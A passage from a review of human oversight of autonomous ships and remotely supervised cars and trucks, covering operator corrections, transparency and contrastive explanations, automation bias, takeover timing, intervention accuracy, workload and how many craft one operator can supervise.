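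The other ship's behaviour offers an independent check. *Intention modeling and inference for autonomous collision avoidance at sea* (2022) uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a statistical model that updates probabilities as evidence arrives, to infer what other ships intend from how they move. A radio report could enter such a model as one more piece of evidence. Suppose the call makes it 90 per cent likely that the ship will slow down. Three minutes later, radar still shows 12 knots. If a ship that meant to slow would look like this only one time in ten, the probability becomes

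(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.47

The report is now no more reliable than a random guess. A planner that weighs several possible intentions, like the one in *Risk-based Autonomous Maritime Collision Avoidance Considering Obstacle Intentions* (2020), could adjust gradually, while a planner that uses only one prediction at a time has to switch abruptly between predictions.

The system can act on some reports with less evidence than others. *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System* describes a car that responds to outside hazard warnings by entering a cautious state, designed to remain safe even if the warning is false. In simulation, this gave a lane-keeping system more time before a collision. A car could sensibly accept a warning on weak evidence but require strong evidence before ignoring an obstacle. This rule is harder to apply at sea because it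 is not always clear which action is cautious. In the crossing, slowing to 6 knots seems careful but could cause the collision.

### How long a correction lasts, and for whom

An operator's correction should end once the fact that justified it is no longer true. In the arbitration-graph method, it ends when the operator hands back control, which suits a car that only needs help getting past one obstacle. A ship's correction may have to last half an hour, during which the operator could turn to another vessel and forget about it.

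The correction therefore needs a check time as well as an end time. If the other ship slows evenly over ten minutes, it should be down to about 9.6 knots after three. If it is still doing 12 knots, the software could suspend the correction, recalculate and alert the operator. A 60-degree starboard turn at that point would still clear the other ship by 1.7 miles, so the delay is acceptable here. With less room to spare, own ship should turn before any discussion by radio.

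On the road, the decision is harder when the scene changes while the operator is still looking at it. Le Large and colleagues leave open how such changes affect the validity of the operator's input, and plan to investigate it. Until this is known, it seems prudent for a correction to lapse whenever something new enters the area it covers.

Both road methods apply a correction to a single car, but other cars will often meet the same obstacle. Telling the whole fleet that cones close the right-hand lane would save every following car a request for help, but telling it to ignore the object above a manhole could be lethal if someone has since removed the cover. A fleet could share facts about a place, with the time they were last checked, and apply each permission to drive through or around something only to the car that received it. Similarly, two ships under one control room both need the information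 that a third ship is slowing down, but a turn that is right for one may be wrong for the other.

### Keeping the operator and the ship in step

An operator who has been away from the screen can easily miss new information. Porathe explains that MUNIN's figure of six ships per operator was based on the operator spending ten minutes of every hour "virtually onboard" each vessel. That leaves up to 50 minutes between visits, and the crossing takes 15 minutes. A colleague could enter a correction, and the ship could change its plan twice, before the operator looks again.

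The display should mark what has changed since the current operator last acknowledged the ship's state. It could show the new closest point of approach beside the old one, with the old one crossed out and a note such as "slowing to 4 knots, by radio, 14:32". A flash of colour that fades after a few seconds would be useless to an operator who arrives five minutes later.

New information can also arrive while an operator's order is on its way to the ship. Suppose the operator clicks the 30-degree starboard turn just as a colleague enters the radio report. The option showed a predicted CPA of 1.1 miles, which the report has made out of date. Each option could carry the number of the prediction it is based on, so that the ship can recognize an outdated order. Since predictions change slightly all the time, the ship could still accept the order if the turn passes the other vessel on the same side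 and by the required margin. Otherwise it could refuse the order, provided it immediately shows the operator the new options.

A countdown limits the time an operator has to act on new information. In Porathe's example screen, the automation will turn in 36 seconds. If a radio call takes 20 seconds, the operator has 16 left to find the ship on the chart, enter the change and check the result. A button that postpones the turn by half a minute would help, as long as the software offers it only when the later turn is still safe. After the correction, the software should recalculate the countdown, because the last safe moment to act has changed.

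The link to the ship can fail just as the operator enters new information. Porathe proposes a copy of the ship's software in the control room. If the entry reaches that copy but not the ship, the screen ashore will show a plan that the ship is not following. The display should mark the entry as "sent" until the ship confirms that it is using the new information.

Withdrawing an entry should take one click, and the preview in Feiler and Diermeyer's planning mode would let operators catch many mistakes before they take effect. Once the craft has acted, though, undoing an entry corrects only the system's information. If own ship has held its course for six minutes because of a false report, deleting the report restores the old prediction, but the 30-degree turn that would have cleared the other ship by 1.1 miles now clears it by less than 0.7.

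## Do explanations help operators judge whether to override?

An operator can correct or override the automation only after noticing that something is wrong with its plan. Suppose the automation proposes a 30-degree starboard turn in the crossing example, where another ship is approaching from the right. The screen can show what the automation detects, predicts and plans to do, including the other ship's speed of 12 knots and the path of the turn. It can also explain that the automation chose the turn over holding course because the ships would then pass 1.1 nautical miles apart instead of colliding.

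The difference matters most when the automation is wrong. If the other ship has in fact slowed to 4 knots, the same turn leads to a near-collision. An operator who has heard about the change by radio can spot the wrong speed on the screen. The explanation doesn't reveal the error, because the software based it on the wrong speed, and it makes a dangerous turn look well justified.

Researchers use "transparency" in two ways. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) follows Endsley in using it only for what the system perceives and does, and calls the reasons "explainability". *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues) uses it for what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A finding that "transparency helps" may therefore be about what the system perceives and does, its reasons, or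 both.

### What navigators understood when the display showed more

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the maritime experiments with navigators. In 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, 34 navigators interpreted information from an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Four versions of the display differed in how much they revealed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

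The researchers measured mental workload, situation awareness and how long navigators took to understand the system's decisions and plans. Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is there (level 1), understanding what it means (level 2) and projecting what will happen next (level 3).

| Measure | With more transparency | With more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | Worse overall, but transparency offset the effect at level 2 |
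| Mental workload | No increase | Worse |
| Time to comprehend | Longer when the display included reasoning | Longer |

The level 2 result is the best argument for showing the system's reasoning, since navigators understood it better even in heavy traffic. They also took longer, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful about using such displays when time is short. An operator with four minutes to respond to a crossing ship probably has time for some extra reading, but a remote driver with two seconds left does not.

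The University of South-Eastern Norway's *Public defense*, an announcement of van de Merwe's doctoral defence, states that transparency makes it easier for operators to decide whether they need to intervene. This is plausible, but it goes further than the experiment. Navigators had to interpret the system's information, and someone can understand a plan without recognising that it is a bad one.

The displays also received more care than many products get. According to the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators, then developed the interface in workshops with five. Design seems to matter a good deal. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 earlier articles, found that transparency mostly improved situation awareness, but some results were mixed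 and depended on how designers had implemented it.

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) had less uniform results in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*. They designed layers of labels, diagrams and simulations, with each layer showing a different part of the system's work, and tested them in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured user satisfaction and used a standard technique to measure situation awareness, interrupting the simulation to ask participants what was going on.

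Participants preferred the level 3 layers, which help people see what will happen next. Navigators who tried Wärtsilä's AIM similarly liked its "play ahead" function. But the layers did not improve situation awareness at every level, and Madsen and colleagues noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. If participants were accepting the system's plan instead of forming their own view, that is a serious problem for an operator veto, which is useful only if the operator sometimes objects.

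### Why this turn and not another?

A contrastive explanation compares the proposed manoeuvre with one the operator might have expected. Jose and colleagues chose this form because social science research indicates that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. A contrastive explanation is also short, because it gives only the main difference between the two options.

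Their method works with a planner that scores each possible route and picks the cheapest. The planner generates routes by adding a fixed change of course and speed to what the autopilot would otherwise do. It then adds up seven costs for each route, covering collision risk, compliance with the COLREGs, departures from the autopilot's course and speed, and changes from the ship's previous course and speed. If S is the situation, τ a route and f one of the costs, then

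total cost: φ(S, τ) = sum of all f(S, τ)

proposed route: τ* = the route with the lowest φ(S, τ)

The software compares the proposal with two other routes. One is the original route, which the ship would follow if it did nothing about the traffic. The other is an alternative with a particular trait, such as "port turn", "reduced speed" or "closer to original route". Many routes may share that trait, so the software picks the cheapest of them:

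alternative: τ′ = the route with the lowest φ(S, τ) among those with the chosen trait

It then looks for the cost on which the proposal gains most over the other route. This is the cost for which the following difference is furthest below zero:

f(S, τ*) − f(S, τ′)

The table below applies this to the crossing. **All its costs are invented**, and it leaves out those that would be zero for all three routes.

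| Cost (invented numbers) | Turn 30° to starboard (proposed) | Hold course and speed (original) | Turn 30° to port (alternative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 10 | 90 | 14 |
| Breach of the COLREGs | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Departure from the autopilot's course | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Change from the previous course | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 30 | 120 | 74 |

Compared with holding course, the starboard turn gains 80 on collision risk and 30 on the COLREGs, so the explanation would be about collision risk. Compared with the port turn, it gains only 4 on collision risk but 40 on the COLREGs, so the explanation would be about the COLREGs.

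A navigator can't interpret a cost of 90, so the software translates each cost into familiar terms. It expresses collision risk as the closest point of approach and a rule breach as the number of the rule. The operator might read that a starboard turn passes at 1.1 miles, holding course leads to a collision, and a port turn conflicts with Rule 15.

To give the operator time to read the explanation, the software simulates the encounter ahead in five-second steps. It prepares the explanation for the first moment when the planner would depart from the autopilot's course or speed.

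The method is biased toward the proposal because it picks only from the costs on which the proposal does better. In the table, holding course is better by 15 on one cost and by 5 on another, but the operator would not see this. The display also looks equally convincing whether the proposal wins by 44 points or by one. Showing the proposal's biggest disadvantage next to its biggest advantage, with some sign of how close the totals are, would be fairer. This would take a little longer to read, but an operator deciding whether to reject a plan needs to know its disadvantages.

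### What four officers made of the explanations

Jose and colleagues tested their display with four experienced mariners who held, or had held, management-level deck officer certificates. Each watched videos of four encounters in calm conditions on a ferry route, two with one other vessel and two with more than one. They could pause and rewind the videos. For each encounter they wrote down whether they accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre, and afterwards they rated the explanations from 0 to 10.

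All four officers accepted both proposals in the encounters with a single vessel. In an encounter with two vessels approaching head-on, three of the four declined the proposal. They wanted to contact the other vessels and then manoeuvre in a way that would break one of the COLREGs. One officer declined the proposal in the remaining encounter.

The officers generally rated the explanations useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning. They also liked having an alternative to compare with the proposal. They were less certain that they had enough information to decide whether to accept it, perhaps partly because the display lacked things they would normally have, such as standard radar plotting tools and live cameras.

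This is evidence that a few officers found the explanations useful, but it cannot show that the explanations led to better or faster decisions, because no encounter was run without them. Participants could also pause, so their speed could not be measured meaningfully, and the researchers say they were not evaluating performance. They acknowledge that the officers may simply have enjoyed something new. Their conclusion that the study "demonstrated" an effective method is therefore too strong.

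The workload finding is equally tentative. The paper reports that explanations can increase workload, but it bases this on a question about how explanations affected officers' ability to react quickly. Officers could expect to react more slowly because they have more to read, without finding the work more demanding.

In the head-on encounter, the most informative part of the study, three experienced officers saw the system's reasons but rejected its plan because they could talk to the other vessels and the planner could not. This suggests that experts can still disagree with a plan after seeing the reasons for it. But one officer said the alternative had helped with the decision to accept the proposal. Because the encounter has no agreed right answer, nobody can tell whether the explanation helped that officer judge the plan or only made it more persuasive.

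### When the proposal is wrong

The main objection to explanations is that they may persuade an operator to accept a wrong plan. People already tend to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Remote operators with a veto face a similar difference in effort, since they can accept a plan without doing anything.

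An experiment must include some wrong advice to show whether explanations help or hinder operators in judging when to override. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) included wrong advice in a simplified ship collision task, reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. Psychology students steered one of two ships on a screen. Sixteen seconds into each encounter, an aid recommended a direction, and the students had eight seconds to decide whether to follow it.

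In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that the aid based its recommendations on safety, efficiency and the collision rules. The aid recommended the wrong direction in 4 of the 32 encounters that required a turn. The second experiment had 56 students, and 8 of the aid's 32 recommendations were wrong. Half of the students saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation.

| Experiment | What participants were told | Wrong advice rejected |
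|---|---|---|
| Earlier study led by Wickens | The aid did not consider the collision rules | 15% |
| Pharmer and colleagues, first experiment | The aid's three criteria, in advance | 32% |
| Pharmer and colleagues, second experiment | The criteria, in advance | 49% |
| Pharmer and colleagues, second experiment | The criteria, and a confidence rating each time | 39% |

The difference between the two groups in the second experiment could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), but the confidence ratings at least did not help students catch errors. The improvement from 15 to 32 per cent is more encouraging, and telling operators in advance what a planner takes into account takes no time during an emergency. But the two figures come from separate studies, and the aid had also changed, since the earlier version did not account for the collision rules.

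The confidence ratings were not very informative either. They ranged only from 65 to 80 per cent, and in the hardest encounters the aid showed 65 to 69 per cent confidence but was right just 59 per cent of the time. More informative ratings might have helped, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a study of uninhabited vehicles with an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time, also found no benefit from confidence information. These findings are a reason to doubt the value of the unexplained "98" on Porathe's ferry display.

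A more basic problem with the second experiment is that rejecting the "wrong" advice was doubtfully the better decision. Students who followed it passed the other ship at an average distance of more than 55 pixels, while those who rejected it passed at about 21. The researchers also considered efficiency and the collision rules when defining the right direction, but the difference in safety is large. The average they report for following wrong advice, 56.6 per cent, is also higher than their figures for both left and right turns, so at least one of these numbers must be mistaken or calculated differently.

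*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence, though from a task further from navigation. In two experiments, students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. An aid recommended one and was right 80 per cent of the time. The fuller display showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which factors, such as rain, it had taken into account. If the aid had missed a factor, that factor's symbol was missing from the graph, so an attentive participant could see the mistake.

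In the first experiment, with 73 students, the fuller display raised the share of correct recommendations they accepted from 88 to 92 per cent. They rejected slightly fewer of the wrong ones, but the difference was not significant. The averages imply that students caught very roughly seven in ten errors with either display. When the researchers pooled this experiment with five others, the result was the same. Fuller information led to more correct acceptances, faster decisions and lower workload, but it did not help people reject wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the aid.

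Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right, raising acceptance of those from 88 to 92 per cent prevents about three needless rejections. If the fuller display also causes people to catch 5 percentage points fewer of the 20 wrong ones, they accept one more bad plan. The display then does more good than harm only if accepting a bad plan is less than about three times as harmful as a needless rejection. For a ship, needlessly replacing one safe turn with another may cause a minute's delay, while accepting a bad turn may cause a collision. A display that improves average accuracy could therefore still make the ship less safe.

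Hiding the recommendation and letting operators work from the information alone could make their decisions worse. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people made better decisions with a recommendation than without one, and that extra information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. This was despite signs that people examined the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation. Hiding the recommendation is also hardly an option under veto.

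The evidence on road vehicles is less informative about operators. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) cites research in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believed the system. It also cites conflicting results on whether explanations reduce or increase over-reliance. A remote operator has more training than a passenger, but may have much less time and may be seeing the street for the first time. Researchers could test whether explanations help operators by having them approve or reject a car's proposed paths, some of them unsafe, with and without reasons.

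### Explanations on demand

If explanations take time to read and may encourage agreement, systems could show them only when operators ask. In the study by Jose and colleagues, one officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the route on the chart was clear enough. Another thought explanations could save time in complex encounters with several ships. Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves, and one suggested that the system offer a first comparison that the operator could change.

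Tatasciore and colleagues tested a form of this by letting students decide on each mission whether to open the fuller display. They expected people to study information more carefully if they had asked for it. Students opened the display on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, although doing so caused no delay and little clutter. Twelve of the 73 students in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never opened it. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate than having either display all the time.

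Students opened the fuller display mainly when a mission looked difficult. They did not open it significantly more often when a wrong choice would cost them more of their bonus. Any display on demand has this weakness, because a plan can be wrong even when the mission looks easy. In the crossing, most operators would see no reason to ask for an explanation of a simple starboard turn behind a ship that has slowed down without their noticing.

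The software could instead decide when to explain. It might do so in heavy traffic, where the navigators tested by van de Merwe and colleagues gained most in understanding. But they also needed more time in heavy traffic, and reading the reasoning added to it. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) proposes adjusting the amount of explanation to an estimate of the operator's current state, to avoid overload. This could help a tired operator, but only if the estimate is correct.

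Another possible trigger is a small difference in total cost between the proposed manoeuvre and the next-best one, which would indicate a close decision. But this trigger would fail when the input is wrong. For example, a false speed for the other ship could give the wrong turn a much lower total cost than the alternatives.

It seems sensible to keep the other ships' assumed speeds and routes on the screen at all times and put the reasons for a proposal behind a click. Operators can check the assumptions against the radar or a radio call, and checking the reasons is of little use if the assumptions are false. An exception might be when the operator has just rejected a proposal. A brief warning such as "this turn crosses ahead of the other ship" would then be worth showing automatically, because it could prevent a worse choice.

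### What mariners say they want

Mariners seem to see reasons both to believe and to doubt that explanations help. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed maritime professionals and nautical students online about a collision-avoidance assistant. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch. They looked at still images of a simple encounter and a crowded one, first without the assistant and then with its decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced that decision.

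Respondents found the assistant's output easy to understand. They mostly disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about statements expressing trust in it. In their comments, they welcomed help building a picture of the traffic, time saved for deeper analysis, and reassurance for young officers. They worried about faulty sensors, jammed or falsified GPS signals, distraction, and more alarms. Several feared that officers would come to depend on the assistant, and one wrote that an officer "would stop thinking by himself".

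Respondents also said that the assistant had rarely changed their minds. They had little reason to change them, because the assistant was always right and they had generally chosen suitable actions already. Their answers do not show that they judged independently, or what they would do if the assistant was wrong.

The reassurance they wanted for young officers may be hard to separate from the dependence they feared. A junior officer gains the most from a second opinion but is the least able to tell when it is wrong. Training could help if it included wrong proposals with convincing explanations from the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, as happened with the navigators who tried AIM. An operator who has seen only good proposals in training may too readily accept the first bad one at sea.

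## How fast and how well do operators step in, and how many craft can one supervise?

Training can prepare operators for a bad plan, but the people running a control room also need to know how often operators will catch one in time. That requires measuring speed and judgement separately, because an operator can respond quickly but make the wrong decision.

### Measuring speed and judgement

Suppose an alarm sounds ashore because another ship is on a crossing course. The operator looks at the right screen after 15 seconds, understands the encounter after 80 and enters a turn after 90. Fourteen minutes after the alarm, the ships are safely past each other. A paper could report any of these four figures as the "response time". Most experiments use the time to first input, because the simulator logs it automatically. The simulator can't log when the operator understands the situation, so researchers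 have to interrupt people, question them afterwards or infer it from their eye movements.

A fast first input is not necessarily a good decision. In the crossing example, an operator who clicks the 30-degree starboard turn within ten seconds, without noticing that the other ship has slowed to 4 knots, causes a near-collision. An operator who spends two minutes checking the speed first does much better. In *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Arholm (2019) had 13 people with maritime experience supervise simulated ships through three incidents. Those who reacted sooner kept further away from the other vessel in one incident, but reaction time made no difference to the distance in the other two.

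An operator can make a necessary intervention, miss one, intervene needlessly, or rightly leave the automation alone. Sensitivity is the share of necessary interventions that the operator makes, and specificity is the share of the automation's sound plans that the operator leaves alone.

| | Overrides made | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 7, including all 4 that were needed | 100% | 25% | 5 of 8 |
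| Operator B | 1, which was needed | 25% | 100% | 5 of 8 |

Both are right five times out of eight, so accuracy alone would not show that A interferes with three good plans and B lets three bad ones through.

Bad plans should be much rarer in service than in this example, so needless overrides would be more of a problem. If one plan in 100 is bad, an operator with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity who reviews 1,000 plans will make 9 justified overrides and 99 needless ones.

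Someone also has to decide beforehand which encounters need an override. Experimenters can have several experts judge each encounter separately, then drop those on which the experts disagree. The remaining encounters have agreed answers, but this method probably removes the hardest ones, such as the head-on meeting in which three of the four officers in Jose and colleagues' study rejected the planner's proposal.

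Researchers can count collisions without first defining the correct response, but collisions are too rare to be the only measure, so they also record how close the craft came to hitting something. They need to count breaches of the COLREGs separately, because a craft can break the rules and still pass at a safe distance.

Studies of drivers who take over from inside an automated car are a poor substitute for experiments with remote operators. Takeover times from these studies leave out the seconds a remote operator needs to find the right vehicle and work out where it is.

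### Twenty seconds or sixty

Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, varied the time available to operators. They used a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. Sixteen licensed navigators and 16 regular video game players supervised the ferry from a simulated control room. The data came from a larger experiment at NTNU, probably the one by Veitch, Alsos and Cheng that also had 32 participants, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

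In the test encounter, the ferry detects a small boat 40 metres away and gradually stops to let it pass. This leaves the ferry in the path of a second boat approaching at about 5 knots. The second boat hits it unless the operator switches to manual control and moves the ferry with a joystick.

Participants supervised either one ferry in light traffic or three in heavy traffic. They had either 20 or 60 seconds before the collision, with or without a request to take over. The table shows how often they took control before the collision.

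| | 20 seconds available | 60 seconds available |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, warning | 100% | 100% |
| One ferry, no warning | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, warning | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, no warning | 0% | 100% |

A minute was always enough, even without a warning. Twenty seconds was enough only under the easiest conditions, and nobody with three ferries and no warning acted in time. These percentages rest on few sessions. The paper does not give the number behind each one, but they are all multiples of 25%, so some may represent only four sessions. In the bottom row, participants with three ferries also had 15 other boats to watch instead of fewer than ten, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more ferries from the effect of more traffic.

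The encounter shows the risk of stopping as a default action. In a 2024 analysis of remote operation on the road, Parr, Harvey and colleagues point out that a minimum-risk condition gives the operator time to understand what has happened. That is true if the craft has stopped somewhere safe. Here the stop created the hazard, and the automation did not correct it. A ferry should check all around it before stopping and keep checking afterwards.

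The warning significantly affected takeover time (p = 0.007), but a system can warn only of problems it has detected. Arholm cites a maritime study of 12 people by Pazouki and colleagues, in which all but one of those without specific training missed a failure that triggered no alarm. Cheng and colleagues made sure their participants kept watching the screens. Real operators might be looking elsewhere, so even the 60-second result may be optimistic.

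### Taking control is only the start

Cheng and colleagues also judged each takeover, calling it adequate if both boats were still more than 15.4 metres away (the combined length of the ferry and one boat) when the operator took control. They then built a Bayesian network, a model of how the conditions affect the probability of each result. In this model, 69 per cent of takeovers were adequate with 60 seconds available but only 20 per cent with 20 seconds.

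Everyone who had 60 seconds took control before the collision, so the other 31 per cent were in time, but a boat was already within 15.4 metres when they took over. At 5 knots, a boat covers that distance in 6 seconds. A control room that recorded only whether operators took over in time would count all of these takeovers as successes.

A weakness of the measure is that it includes the first boat, which the ferry had stopped to let past. That boat might have been within 15.4 metres because of what the automation did, no matter how quickly the operator responded.

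Ten sessions ended in a collision before the participant took over, and three more ended in one afterwards. In the model, the chance of a collision after a takeover is 13 per cent, and only 12 per cent of manoeuvres are adequate. To be rated adequate, a participant had to have a strategy and keep both boats more than 15.4 metres away throughout. This is a strict standard for a narrow canal, and an "inadequate" manoeuvre could still have avoided contact. Even so, the results are a reason for interfaces to offer a ready-made escape manoeuvre, since someone who takes the joystick with a boat 6 seconds away otherwise has to invent one.

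Unexpectedly, participants who had 60 seconds sometimes let both boats come within 15.4 metres after they took over, but those who had 20 seconds never did. This is probably because the analysis of manoeuvring left out the ten sessions that had already ended in a collision, all of which must have had the 20-second limit. Leaving them out removed the slowest participants and made the rest of the 20-second group look better. Any study that judges manoeuvres only after a successful takeover has this problem.

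Navigators and gamers did not differ significantly on any measure, including takeover time (p = 0.99). This suggests that operators of a small canal ferry may not need a background at sea to recognise an approaching boat and move out of its way. The result does not justify staffing a control room for ocean-going ships with gamers, because the task involved one type of encounter at very low speed and hardly tested the COLREGs, ship handling in waves or radio communication. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

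### Unnecessary interventions

An operator can also be too ready to act. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people act as remote operators watching three, five, seven or nine automated cars at once, with a separate 15-minute trial for each fleet size. Each car appeared in a video of a drive around a simulated Coventry. Participants had to spot stuck cars and call another operator to deal with them, but did not assist or drive the cars themselves.

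The screen showed the view ahead of each car, a timer that ran while it was stationary and a short message such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights". A coloured border showed the car's own assessment. It was green while the car was moving, normally turned amber after 10 seconds at a standstill, and was red if the car could not determine whether it would be able to continue. Near the end of each trial, the researchers left out the amber alert for one car's last stop. Half of these stops required an intervention.

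Participants in Bogg and Birrell's study called for help more often without the amber alert, both when a car was stuck (p = 0.004) and when it was not (p = 0.002). The alert therefore reduced unnecessary interventions, as the paper's subtitle claims, but it also reduced needed ones. Bogg and Birrell had expected people to overlook stuck cars without the alert.

The researchers suggest that an unresolved situation creates psychological pressure to act, and that the alert relieves this pressure by making the car seem aware of its surroundings. A simpler and at least equally likely explanation is that participants had learned to expect the amber alert as reassurance and became suspicious when it didn't appear. The instructions had told them that amber meant the car had stopped, but probably only temporarily. The altered stop also always came last for that car, so tiredness or practice may have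 contributed.

The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (r = 0.83). Stops for passengers getting in or out lasted 45 seconds on average and accounted for 54 per cent of all unnecessary interventions. Traffic lights accounted for 22 per cent, congestion for 17 and pedestrians for 6. Participants could not see whether the passengers were making progress, and some asked for a camera inside the car or more messages. An update such as "one passenger still boarding" would probably prevent many needless interventions without discouraging the operator from helping a car that is stuck.

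The car's message had the strongest influence on participants' decisions. They intervened 92 per cent of the time when the car requested it and left the car alone 94 per cent of the time when it did not. These figures measure agreement with the car, not accuracy, because some of the stuck cars did not request help. An operator who follows the message almost every time adds little protection when the message is wrong.

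Bogg and Birrell recommend that a car confirm when all is well and send nothing when it is unsure. One advantage is that if the message system breaks down, the operator will notice the missing confirmation and look. But a car that is confidently wrong would still send the confirmation. Reporting observable facts, such as an open door or a green light, and letting the operator compare them with the video seems safer.

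### Boredom, workload and the number of craft

The evidence on boredom is mixed. Cheng and colleagues had participants monitor the ferries for either 5 or 30 minutes before the encounter. The longer wait did not significantly affect how quickly participants took over (p = 0.16), but it did affect how well they had the situation under control. The study varied only the waiting time, and half an hour in a laboratory, with an experimenter nearby and a test clearly coming, is probably less boring than a night shift.

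In the Swedish study *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues, 2023), 15 people each supervised ten simulated trucks driving between two transport hubs. Some mentioned boredom after an hour and a half, even though the researchers had planned five events to keep them occupied. All the participants were recruited within the truck maker Scania. Most worked on developing automated or remotely operated vehicles, while one was a control room operator and one managed a fleet of ordinary trucks.

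The five events required different responses:

- Roadworks delayed some trucks, and the operator did not have to do anything.
- A truck's sensors could not confirm that a puddle was safe, so the operator drove it through.
- A bathtub blocked part of the road, and the operator gave a truck permission to cross the side line.
- A truck needed the operator to drive it to a loading bay.
- A truck's sensors malfunctioned, and the operator ordered a safe stop.

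Several operators missed incoming alarms. Each alert appeared at the top of the screen for only a few seconds, to avoid distracting operators busy with another truck. It also stayed in a less prominent list until the operator dealt with it, but the list was evidently not noticeable enough. Participants also asked for alarms to be ranked by priority so that they would know when to drop one task for another. Priority should depend on more than the truck's own condition. A broken-down truck at the entrance to a hub can hold up all the others, while the same fault in a parking area may be able to wait.

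Several participants said one person could easily monitor ten trucks as long as nothing else was going on. They worried about several trucks needing help at once. Switching between monitoring, assistance and driving bothered them less than the researchers had expected. These are opinions. The study did not report response times, which would have been hard to interpret anyway because participants were thinking aloud.

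Arholm's results suggest that such opinions are a weak guide. Participants who felt more aware of the situation also thought they had performed better (r = 0.61), but this feeling was not significantly related to how far they stayed from the other vessel. Arholm assigned them to supervise one, three or six ships. Each person completed four half-hour sessions, one of them uneventful. In each of the others, another ship broke the COLREGs, a vessel suddenly appeared on the chart, or the operator's own ship lost its rudder. The control room had no audible alarms.

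| | 1 ship | 3 ships | 6 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Perceived workload (higher is heavier) | 1.80 | 2.58 | 2.66 |
| Average reaction time | 37 s | 25 s | 52 s |

Workload was significantly higher with six ships than with one, and participants felt less aware of the situation. Most of the increase appeared by three ships, which suggests that the burden comes largely from having to divide attention at all. Reaction time and closest point of approach (CPA) did not differ significantly between the groups, but the groups were so small that only a very large difference would have been significant. Individual reaction times varied by around 30 seconds, so reliably detecting a real 15-second difference would take about 60 people in each group.

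The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that one person can safely supervise six ships. The MUNIN project's plan for six ships per operator does not show this either, and the number is better treated as a planning assumption. According to Arholm, MUNIN's report did not explain how the project had arrived at the number or tested it, and it marked the results as inconclusive.

An operator supervising several craft can also give a command to the wrong one. Cheng and colleagues reproduce an earlier list of errors that includes this mistake for ships. A command panel should therefore display the name and picture of the selected craft next to the button, and it should never switch to another craft automatically when an alarm arrives.

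### Delay and what the operator can see

None of these four experiments varied communication delay or video quality, so their results should not be applied to a slow or blurred link without further tests. A half-second round-trip delay would use up only 2.5 per cent of the 20 seconds in the ferry encounter, while a picture that froze for 5 seconds would use up a quarter of it. Delay matters more for steering, and Parr and colleagues consider guidance by small manoeuvres less vulnerable to it than direct control.

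In the truck study, the driving station had a narrow field of view, and participants found it hard to get an overview. The monitoring station had more camera pictures, but Andersson and colleagues found that people hardly used them while driving because they were not within easy reach. One participant felt they had no choice but to trust the system, and others asked who would be liable if they hit something they could not properly see. The driving station should therefore include every view a driver needs, even if this means duplicating screens.

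### How many craft: the fan-out estimate

Fan-out is an estimate, from robotics research, of how many machines one person can handle. It depends on how long a craft can be left alone after receiving help and how long each intervention takes:

fan-out = 1 + time alone / intervention time

While one craft runs by itself, the operator can attend to others, one after another, until the first needs help again. Robotics researchers call the time a craft runs by itself "neglect time". The ROADS study instead used the term for the time a stopped car waits for attention.

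Suppose a car runs for an average of 10 minutes before it needs help, about as long as in Bogg and Birrell's trials, and each intervention takes 1 minute. While that car runs, the operator can help ten others, so the fan-out, or the number of cars one operator can supervise, is 1 + 10/1 = 11.

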